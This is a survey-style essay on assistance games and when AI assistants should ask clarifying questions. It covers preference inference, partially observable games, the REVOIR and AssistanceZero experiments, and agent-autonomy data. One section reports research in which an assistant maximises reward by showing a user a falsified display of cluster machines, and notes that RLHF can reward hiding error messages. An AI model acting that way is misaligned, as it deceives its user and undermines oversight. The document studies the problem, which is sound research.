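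In the solutions, the human chooses actions that show the robot what she wants. Suppose she wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. This wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. With three ingredients, pairs that played this way always made the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot learned by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, they failed to make the right dish up to half the time.

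This signal works only if both sides understand it, so Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, with four recipes. When the human taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she made Boltzmann errors. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she made Boltzmann errors. A pilot study with real people found some signs of teaching, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

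*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make about how a person behaves. A "literal" human simply pursues her goal, while a "pedagogic" one acts to teach a robot that takes her literally. The paper proves that a robot that expects teaching from a literal human always does worse than one that takes a pedagogic human literally. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet therefore has reason to build one that takes people literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* disputes this, arguing that a robot that expects teaching also responds more readily to a person's cues.

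Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the choice by learning the human's policy from data. For their Minecraft building assistant, they recorded five people over 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. They compared several models of how people build. Models that simply maximise reward matched people poorly. The two they trained finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. A model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning finished 26%.

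They fixed that model as the human's policy and trained an assistant on the resulting POMDP. In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the human model's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. It could not ask questions in words, but it could treat corrections as answers, and participants liked how it learned from them. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other wrong ones.

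### Learning to understand each other over many rounds

All these methods assume that at least one player starts with a good model of the other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what two players can achieve if they have to develop a shared code as they play. In each of T rounds, the human sees the value parameter θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant also sees the reward and can use it as a clue, which the robot in the kitchen example could not do.

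They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (reward actually earned)

Their algorithms guarantee that with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

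No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Suppose the human's actions serve only as signals, and she has k of them. The assistant can attach one response to each signal, so k responses have to serve every preference she might have. Picking the k responses that satisfy the most preferences is a well-known covering problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the maximum is NP-hard. This limit is for the worst case, so many actual games may allow much better results.

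The guarantee depends on dividing the work between the human and the assistant. The human's algorithm computes a good joint plan from the preferences so far, carries out the human's part of it, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate learning rule for each human action and adapts quickly when the plan changes. It can use any standard learning method that handles occasional changes well. The human's part is harder to accept, because she has to run an optimisation over all her past preferences. The theorem doesn't cover someone who simply does what comes naturally.

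It also requires the sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. If an opponent instead picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, and the human has one signal fewer than there are preferences, the opponent can always find a preference that the pair will get right at most half the time. With three preferences and two signals, the pair falls short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. With five or more preferences, by the same argument, the pair can't reach even the 63% target. Real people aren't opponents, but their preferences may well depend on what the assistant has just done.

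### When the human can't see everything

A person using an AI assistant often can't see what it is working on. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends the game so that each player gets its own partial observations. Both may now have private information, so the problem is NEXP-hard again. The assistant can also affect what the person sees.

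This sometimes works in the human's favour. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she expects to lose 0.5 by running it, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. RLHF, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

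Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant "interferes" when it could have given the human a more informative view without changing the effect on the world or the immediate reward. One view is less informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce it by blurring the other. They prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing the human doesn't and the human plays her best response.

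An assistant with private knowledge may have to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose she picks a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system. If it can't tell her, its best option is to hide the incompatible ones. Considered as a single action, this removes information. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, when interference is judged by what the human can learn if she knows the assistant's whole policy. This extends Good's result, that free information never hurts, to two cooperating players.

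The cluster example is more troubling because the assistant hides the truth from a person to find out what she wants. She is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later it will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Getting that later choice right is worth 10, while getting her present choice right is worth 1.

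Suppose both machines on offer now have CPUs, one from each maker. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her favourite maker, and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. But it can alter the display so that one machine appears to have GPUs. Her pick then reveals the preference that matters later, although she has only an even chance of ending up with her favourite maker now. If each preference is equally likely and independent of the other, the expected rewards are:

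| Plan | Present job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display; she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display; she picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display; she uses her pick as a code for GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display; she also says which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Using her pick as a code would work as well as the false display, but she would have to ignore the machines in front of her and follow a convention nobody has explained. If she picks what she likes, the assistant's best response is to mislead her. In this model, misleading her is for her own benefit, because the reward counts only the two jobs. If the reward also subtracted more than 4.5 points for how much she minded being misled, the assistant would show her the truth.

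One remedy is to let her say what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the two can send each other messages freely, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she takes what she sees at face value and picks the option she prefers, and the assistant doesn't interfere. The messages carry everything each needs to know from the other, so neither has to use the display or the choice of machine as a signal. This depends on messages going both ways. In the cluster example, letting only the assistant send messages changes nothing, because the assistant is missing information that she has.

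The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues say of a companion theorem, about messages from the assistant to the human, that real communication takes time and effort and that the two will sometimes misunderstand each other. In the cluster example, telling the truth and asking is worth 11, only 0.5 more than the false display. The false display is therefore better if answering lowers the user's payoff by more than 0.5, or if the assistant misreads her answer more than 5% of the time, since each misreading loses the 10 points for the later job. A user with many small decisions to make could easily find questions that annoying, which is why Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to matter in practice.

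### People who make more mistakes when they see more

Human error gives an assistant a separate reason to hold information back, even when neither side has secrets. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a human must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which tells her only which setting is better. A human who never made mistakes would earn 4 on average with either one.

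Suppose she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so that she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. This lowers her average to 3.86, so the assistant does better to show her the summary.

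The difference is small and depends on β. At β = 0.5, for instance, the manual is better, by 3.71 to 3.52. The difference also depends on taking the Boltzmann model literally. In that model, the manual causes mistakes because it reveals that the stakes are low, not because it is long or hard to read. An assistant that hid information on this basis would need good evidence that its user errs in this way.

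A simulation of shopping for one of five products combines both reasons for interfering. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number. The assistant sees the second for some of the products and can hide products from her. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew the second number for only two. As her choices became more reliable, hiding four products led to greater losses because her knowledge of the first numbers went unused. An assistant with no information of its own did best by hiding nothing.

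## How do present-day assistants decide when to ask, and does it help?

The assistants in these games choose from short lists of values, actions and signals. A language-model assistant has no such lists. A user who asks it to plan breakfast could mean countless things, and the assistant could word its questions in countless ways. An exact planner would need a list of every possible intent and question, along with the probability of each answer given each intent.

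Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the probabilities a language model assigns to text often shift with things that don't matter, such as typos or the length of a reply. Their assistant, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), therefore gets the missing numbers by having the model score a small set of guesses instead.

### How REVOIR chooses

In the version that answers factual questions, each turn goes like this:

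1. The language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
2. The model writes five candidate questions.
3. For every pairing of a question with a guess, the model plays a user who means that and writes a reply, making 25 replies in all.
4. After each imagined reply, REVOIR updates its weights, drafts a final answer and scores the draft against the guesses. The average score for a question estimates how well the assistant would do after asking it.
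5. REVOIR subtracts the cost of the question and the reply, then compares the best question with answering at once. It asks only if asking comes out ahead.

Users set the penalty for each message by saying how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within that limit has no penalty, and one twice as long as the limit has a penalty of 1, equal to the value of the best possible answer.

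Drafting answers this way weakens the guarantee that a free answer never hurts. Good's proof assumes that the agent picks the best action from a fixed set, but a language model writes a new draft each time, and the draft it writes after hearing the user's reply could be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a replacement. Suppose each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of scoring within ε of the best possible answer, scores span a range D, and the assistant picks the best of K drafts. Asking is sure to help on average if the reply raises the best achievable score by more than:

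ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

If scores run from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the reply must be worth more than 0.24 with one draft but only about 0.06 with three. REVOIR writes one draft in this task to save computation.

### Asking first or waiting for a correction

Most earlier methods assume that the conversation ends when the assistant answers. In practice a user can reply "no, I meant the other one", so a wrong answer also brings information. REVOIR adds this to the value of acting:

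value of acting ≈ expected score now + (1 − largest weight) × (expected score after a correction − cost of the correction)

The factor (1 − largest weight) is a rough estimate of how likely the user is to object.

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance she means the 1947 film and a 40% chance she means the 1994 remake. The right answer is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question or make a correction subtracts c. If the first answer is final, answering at once has an expected value of 0.6 and asking has a value of 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.4. If she can correct it, answering at once has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − c), or 1 − 0.4c. For any positive c, this is better than asking, because she has to explain herself only 40% of the time.

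That conclusion depends on the wrong answer doing no harm and on the user noticing it. If a wrong first attempt also does her harm h, asking is better once h exceeds 1.5c. If c is 0.1, asking is better when she would overlook more than one wrong answer in six. REVOIR's cost function can include harm from wrong actions, but in the experiment with corrections it penalized only words.

### Does it work on ambiguous questions?

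The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each paired with several possible meanings. One language model simulated the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. In half the tests its answer was final, and in the other half the simulated user could correct it up to five times.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximises information gain, the expected fall in the assistant's uncertainty about what the user means. This is a special case of the same calculation. If the reward for acting is log b(θ), the logarithm of the assistant's own belief in the true intent, its expected value is minus the entropy H(b), the standard measure of uncertainty. When questions cost nothing and no correction can follow, the gain from asking is then:

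H(b) − expected H(b after the answer)

This quantity doesn't depend on whether the answer would change what the assistant does. Another method had the assistant ask questions until its uncertainty fell below a set threshold. A third, called ReAct, prompted the model to write a short thought and then decide whether to ask or answer.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the word budget each user set shown as small or large.

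| Method | Questions | Score, first answer final | Questions and corrections | Score, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
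| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Given the right answer to reword | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The model scored only 0.619 even when it was given the right answer, so asking questions could raise its score by at most about 0.12 over answering immediately. With a large budget, REVOIR achieved nearly half of that gain. The information-gain version asked many more questions and scored about the same. On GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable small model, when the first answer was final, the two methods based on uncertainty asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR and had similar scores.

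The scores may be similar partly because the model was instructed to merge any interpretations that the same answer would satisfy. Nearly every difference between the remaining interpretations therefore affected the answer, so learning what the user meant was almost the same as learning what to say. Information gain should do worse where many differences in intent don't change the best action.

REVOIR helps more by reducing the number of questions than by improving the answers. Plain ReAct scored about as well on the small model but put roughly twice as many questions and corrections to the user. It also used about a quarter as much computation as REVOIR did with a small budget. When the first answer was final, taking 20 ReAct samples and choosing among them gave the highest score of any method (0.564), but this used more than three times as much computation as the most computation-heavy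 REVOIR setting. Designers therefore have little reason to prefer REVOIR here unless they want to save the user's time.

When corrections were possible, REVOIR was the only method that relied on them to ask fewer questions. Its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9 with the largest budget but rose slightly with the smallest, even though REVOIR still asked fewer questions.

GPT-5.4-mini has a setting for how much it reasons before replying. With ReAct, it asked very few questions at any setting above "low", and its answers did not steadily improve with more reasoning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. All the models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest ones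 may behave differently.

An assistant can sometimes answer for several interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered immediately than with any method that allowed it to ask. On the Santa question, it listed actors from several versions of the story. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so covering every interpretation worked well. This approach suits many factual questions, but an assistant that is about to delete a file or cook a meal usually has to choose one interpretation.

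The researchers compared the simulated users with nine people from their university, who read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted ten of the 18 answers that it rejected. In six of the disagreements, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss some of the mistakes that REVOIR relies on them to correct, which would make asking first more valuable than these tests suggest.

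REVOIR handled dismissive users better than ReAct did. In one test, the simulated user answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept its advantage even though its model of the user didn't include such replies. ReAct's scores fell as the share of dismissive replies rose further.

### Does it work in the kitchen?

The second experiment, on a benchmark called ADAPT, is closer to the household robots of the earlier puzzles. An agent prepares breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects, without knowing the user's preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the methods it was compared with could ask as they went. All of them used Llama-3.1-70B.

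| Method, with users new to it | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| STaR-GATE (fine-tuned) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose own preferences were among the examples in its prompt. The better fine-tuned method satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, still more than the fine-tuned methods.

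The rule for when to ask explains only part of this. In one version of REVOIR, each guess was a complete set of preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. When REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference, it reached 49 to 52% with about the same number of questions. Both versions used the same rule, so the gain came from how REVOIR represented its belief. The comparison also has no version that keeps separate probabilities but never asks, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the answers rather than from better guesses.

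REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and the breakfast results suggest that this may make it stop asking too early. It stopped after about two questions, even though each one lowered the score by just 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point, and knowing every preference would have raised the score to 65.5%. As in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, a series of questions may have been worth asking even though no single one looked worthwhile. But asking more isn't enough by itself, because the agent that always asked put 22 questions to the user and still satisfied only about half the preferences.

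In both experiments, the right answer is also fixed in advance. The simulated user knows what she wants, and her requests concern milk, drinks or the facts about a film. Neither experiment tests an assistant that asks about moral values, where the person may be unsure of the answer or the choice may affect someone else.

### Learning from what people do

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant faces the same problem of too many possible goals but can't ask questions in words. Each goal is a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and a mistake loses one. Only the person can see the plan of the house.

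An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with extra rewards and hints, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A single neural network outputs a probability for each block type at each position, a prediction of what the person will do next, an estimate of future reward, and a suggested action. During training, a search procedure uses these outputs to simulate sequences of moves. It averages the reward over the predicted goals because the real goal is hidden. Paired with the same simulated person as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results.

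Like the better household version of REVOIR, AssistanceZero keeps separate probabilities for small parts of θ. This makes a huge set of goals manageable but loses some of the connections between the parts.

The 16 people who rated the assistant each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of the three helpers they rated, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small, but it shows that an assistant trained on a simulated person can help real people.

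### Training models to ask better questions

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the result. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation.

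In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) do much the same for image generation. They take a detailed description of a photograph, remove up to 15 details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes a prompt for the image generator. The assistant's reward is the share of the removed details that it recovers in the prompt.

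This reward adds up the value of every question in the conversation. If V(hₜ) is the best expected result after t answers, the middle terms cancel:

[V(h₁) − V(h₀)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + ⋯ + [V(h_q) − V(h_{q−1})] = V(h_q) − V(h₀)

V(h₀) is fixed by the original request, so training on the final result rewards the total value of the questions. This training can also credit a question that is useful only because of what it lets the assistant ask next, which REVOIR's one-step rule can't do.

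With a patient simulated user and one question for each missing detail, training raised the share of missing details recovered from 28% to 78%. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the models' questions rather than their guesses.

Training helped the models less with deciding when to stop asking. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training had fixed the number of questions in advance, so the models had no practice in choosing it. Training with simulated users who lost patience didn't help with impatient users either.

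M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a picture, described it to the assistant, and answered as many of its questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the rounds used the trained assistant and half the untrained one. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The dialogue improved the match between the final image and the target by 0.016 on a similarity scale with the trained assistant, compared with 0.0085 with the untrained one. However, the trained assistant's questions and people's answers to them were longer, so people read and wrote more in total.

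This is some of the best evidence that better questions help real users, though answering was unusually easy for participants, who could look at exactly what they were supposed to want. They also decided when the questions ended, so the study tests what an assistant should ask much more than when it should ask.

Other training methods have had less success, possibly in part because of their choice of reward. STaR-GATE favours conversations that make an ideal response more likely, and in the breakfast task it did no better than an untrained model. Reflection-DPO shows a model what a better-informed teacher would have done, then has it write the question it should have asked. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted this method to CondAmbigQA, the trained model scored about 0.45, worse than answering immediately. They suspect that it learned to ask questions that made the wording of a reference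 answer more likely rather than questions that led to better answers. Their training set was also small, so the method may be capable of better results.

### What deployed assistants do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare data on how often a commercial agent asks, drawn from 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is consistent with the finding about reasoning effort, which compared different amounts of reasoning on the same questions.

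Only some of these stops concern what the user wants. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%, and both are roughly questions about θ. In other cases it needed test results (21%), passwords or other access (12%), or approval to go ahead (11%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories.

Experienced users rely more on correcting the agent as it works. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Under REVOIR's calculation, this pattern is preferable when mistakes are easy to fix, and most mistakes may be. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

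Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, could also affect how many questions it asks. To find out whether the questions were worth asking, researchers would have to compare results with and without them, as M R and colleagues did for images, because counting them isn't enough.

Developers' published guidance favours asking but leaves the model to judge when. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "clarifying questions as appropriate". An earlier list of the document's rules, in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, has stating assumptions and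 asking questions as a guideline, below the firmer rules. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 ("An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI").

The 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Correcting the assistant afterwards would be too late. Even an assistant that is 95% sure it has understood should ask first if losing the files would be more than 20 times as bad for the user as answering a question.

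## Under what conditions does asking lead the agent to the right values?

An assistant that asks before it deletes files can still misunderstand its user, and an assistant that understands its user perfectly may have learned by deleting the files first. Asking can succeed in three different senses:

- The agent's belief settles on the truth. The probability it gives to the true value parameter, θ*, approaches 1.
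- The agent acts almost as well as if it had known θ* from the start. Its shortfall, including any penalties for asking, is its regret. As in repeated assistance games, the usual target is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps T.
- The agent does little harm while it learns. The total expected damage stays below some limit, however long the agent runs.

Few people would call an agent safe if it wrecked 1,000 homes while learning, even if it ended up with a true belief and never made another mistake. Yet the average regret of such an agent shrinks to zero.

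### What a growing pile of answers needs

Suppose θ has a finite number of possible settings. After answers r₁ to rₜ, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the true setting θ* against any rival θ as:

log odds = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [Pr(rᵢ | θ*) ÷ Pr(rᵢ | θ)]

If the agent's model of how the owner answers is right, the errors are independent, and the two candidate settings of the owner's values predict different answers, each new answer raises the log odds of the true setting on average, and the odds grow without limit as answers accumulate. For example, if an owner answers correctly 80% of the time, ten answers will typically include eight right ones and two wrong ones. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 4 and each wrong one divides them by 4, so an agent that started at even odds reaches 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

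The formula also shows how asking can fail. If the prior probability of θ* is zero, no number of answers will raise it, and the agent may become confident in the wrong values. Suppose the household robot keeps asking its owner whether she values the robot or the object more. It assumes that she values one more than the other and that she answers correctly nine times in ten. In fact she values them equally and picks an answer at random. After 100 replies, one answer will typically lead by about eight, and the robot will put the odds in its favor at 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. If the other answer later leads by as much, the robot will be just as sure of the opposite.

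A low prior does much less damage than a zero prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever its prospects look bad. The paper's upper bound on the expected number of handovers is proportional to ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. Cutting w from one in ten to one in a million raises the bound only sixfold, but at w = 0 there is no bound. Designers therefore have good reason to include unlikely candidates in the prior.

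Different values must also produce different answers. Suppose one owner wants the robot to avoid fires because the robot might burn, and another because it would carry smoke into the hallway. If the robot only asks whether it should take the long route when there is a fire, both owners say yes. Every term in the sum is then zero, so more answers don't change the odds. The robot can still choose the right routes without knowing the reason. But if it later has to decide whether to run a machine that makes smoke but can't damage it, those answers won't help.

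Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which is common when an agent learns from behavior. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Some rewards may also be impossible to observe. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which an agent can go left, up or right. Going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to a snake or to treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. If even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. Their algorithm explores for a while, then assumes the worst about any reward it still can't see, so it takes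 the gold. The agent may miss the treasure, but this is the best choice in the worst case. They prove that the algorithm reaches this cautious policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) guarantees that the agent will find the best policy if it can always get from any situation to any other, can observe every reward in at least some situations, and never sees a false reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists similar conditions and calls the need to observe every reward restrictive. The agent is also likely to see some false rewards, because people are unlikely to give truthful feedback all the time.

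The values must also stay the same. Suppose an assistant has asked its user 50 times whether she prefers coffee to tea, with answers that are right 80% of the time, and her preference then switches to tea. Coffee leads by about 30 answers, and every ten new answers cut the lead by about six. An assistant that assumes her taste is fixed therefore needs about 50 more answers to return to even odds between the two.

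Finally, the agent must ask before it does anything irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries one immediately learns which it was, but half the time it is then stuck with low reward. Some definitions of regret don't count this as a failure, because they compare the agent's choices only with what is still possible from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

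### When the answer model is wrong

Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets the same answer from five people, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is right are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. But if all five are repeating the same article, the agent has in effect one answer, and the odds are 4 to 1. An agent that treats those five answers as independent will be 99.9% sure when it should be 80% sure.

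This matters most when mistakes are serious. Suppose acting on the answer gains 1 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains 0. The agent should act only if it is more than about 99% sure. It expects to gain 0.9 by acting on the five copied answers, but it will lose 19.2 on average. More copies make the agent more confident without changing the risk.

A little doubt about the answer model can make the agent much less overconfident. Suppose the agent allows a 10% chance that the five answers were copies. The probability that all five are right is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.375. The probability that all five are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.020. The odds that the answers are right fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 18 to 1. After 20 identical answers, they would be only about 4.5 to 1, because 20 independent people would almost never agree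 so completely. Such agreement is evidence of copying, which the agent can use only if it has considered that possibility.

Some mistakes in the answer model do less damage than others. If the owner answers correctly 60% of the time and the agent assumes 80%, the agent will be overconfident early on, but enough independent answers will still lead it to the truth. A systematic bias is worse. Suppose an owner values the robot more but says "the object" 60% of the time, perhaps out of modesty. After 100 answers, an agent that assumes 80% accuracy will typically have odds of 4²⁰, about a trillion to 1, in favor of the wrong conclusion.

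The owner's biased answers are still informative, and they are a problem only when the agent doesn't know the bias. If the agent knew that people who value the robot more say so 40% of the time, while everyone else says so 10% of the time, it could easily tell from 100 answers which kind of owner she is.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that pays for expert answers while learning to correct their bias. In one example, the quantity to predict is either −0.3 or 0.3, and the expert's answer is always too high by 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a number between −1 and 1 that the agent can see. An agent that has learned this rule can subtract the error and predict perfectly. Without the correction, its error at x = 1 would be 0.3, the same as if it had guessed 0 without asking. Assuming that a fixed linear rule gives the best correction, the paper proves a limit on regret that includes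 the mistakes the agent makes while learning that rule.

Errors in what people say about their values are harder to correct, because an agent can learn a correction only if it can check some answers against the truth. A person who values something at 0.5 and overstates it by 0.2 gives the same answer as one who values it at 0.7 and reports it accurately. The agent can't tell these two people apart by repeating the question, so it needs other evidence, such as what each gives up to get the thing.

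### Why a good agent may stop asking while still unsure

Suppose an assistant serves a drink every morning. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the assistant is 95% sure that its user wants coffee. It can ask her and get a perfect answer, but asking carries a penalty of 2. The answer would add an average of 0.05 per breakfast, so asking is worthwhile only if more than 40 breakfasts are left. With 30 left, the assistant should serve coffee without asking. The next day it has 29 left and even less reason to ask. The assistant can therefore follow the best policy and never find out whether it was right, if nothing else reveals her taste.

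In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) find the same pattern in a more general problem. Their agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only if it accepts a penalty c. If it knows how many choices it will make, the best strategy is to observe the reward for a while and then stop for good. Once the agent declines to look, it faces the same problem at the next step with less time to use the information, so it has even less reason to look. If c is high enough, it should never look.

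Some rewards are never worth asking about. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs once in every game whatever the player does.

An agent learns more slowly when each observation of a reward subtracts an amount c from its total. Suppose two options differ by Δ in average reward. Telling which is better takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, which lose the agent about c/Δ² in total. Choosing the worse option for all n steps loses Δn. The worst case is when these two losses are about equal, which happens when Δ is around (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret then grows as n^(2/3). In the ordinary version of the problem, nothing is subtracted for seeing a reward and each observation loses at most Δ, so the worst-case regret grows only as n^(1/2). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, the regret is 10,000 with the subtraction and 1,000 without it.

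An agent that looks only one observation ahead often stops too soon here as well, so Krueger and colleagues' method estimates how many observations it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent keeps observing as long as the total penalty for that many observations is small compared with what it expects to lose by committing now.

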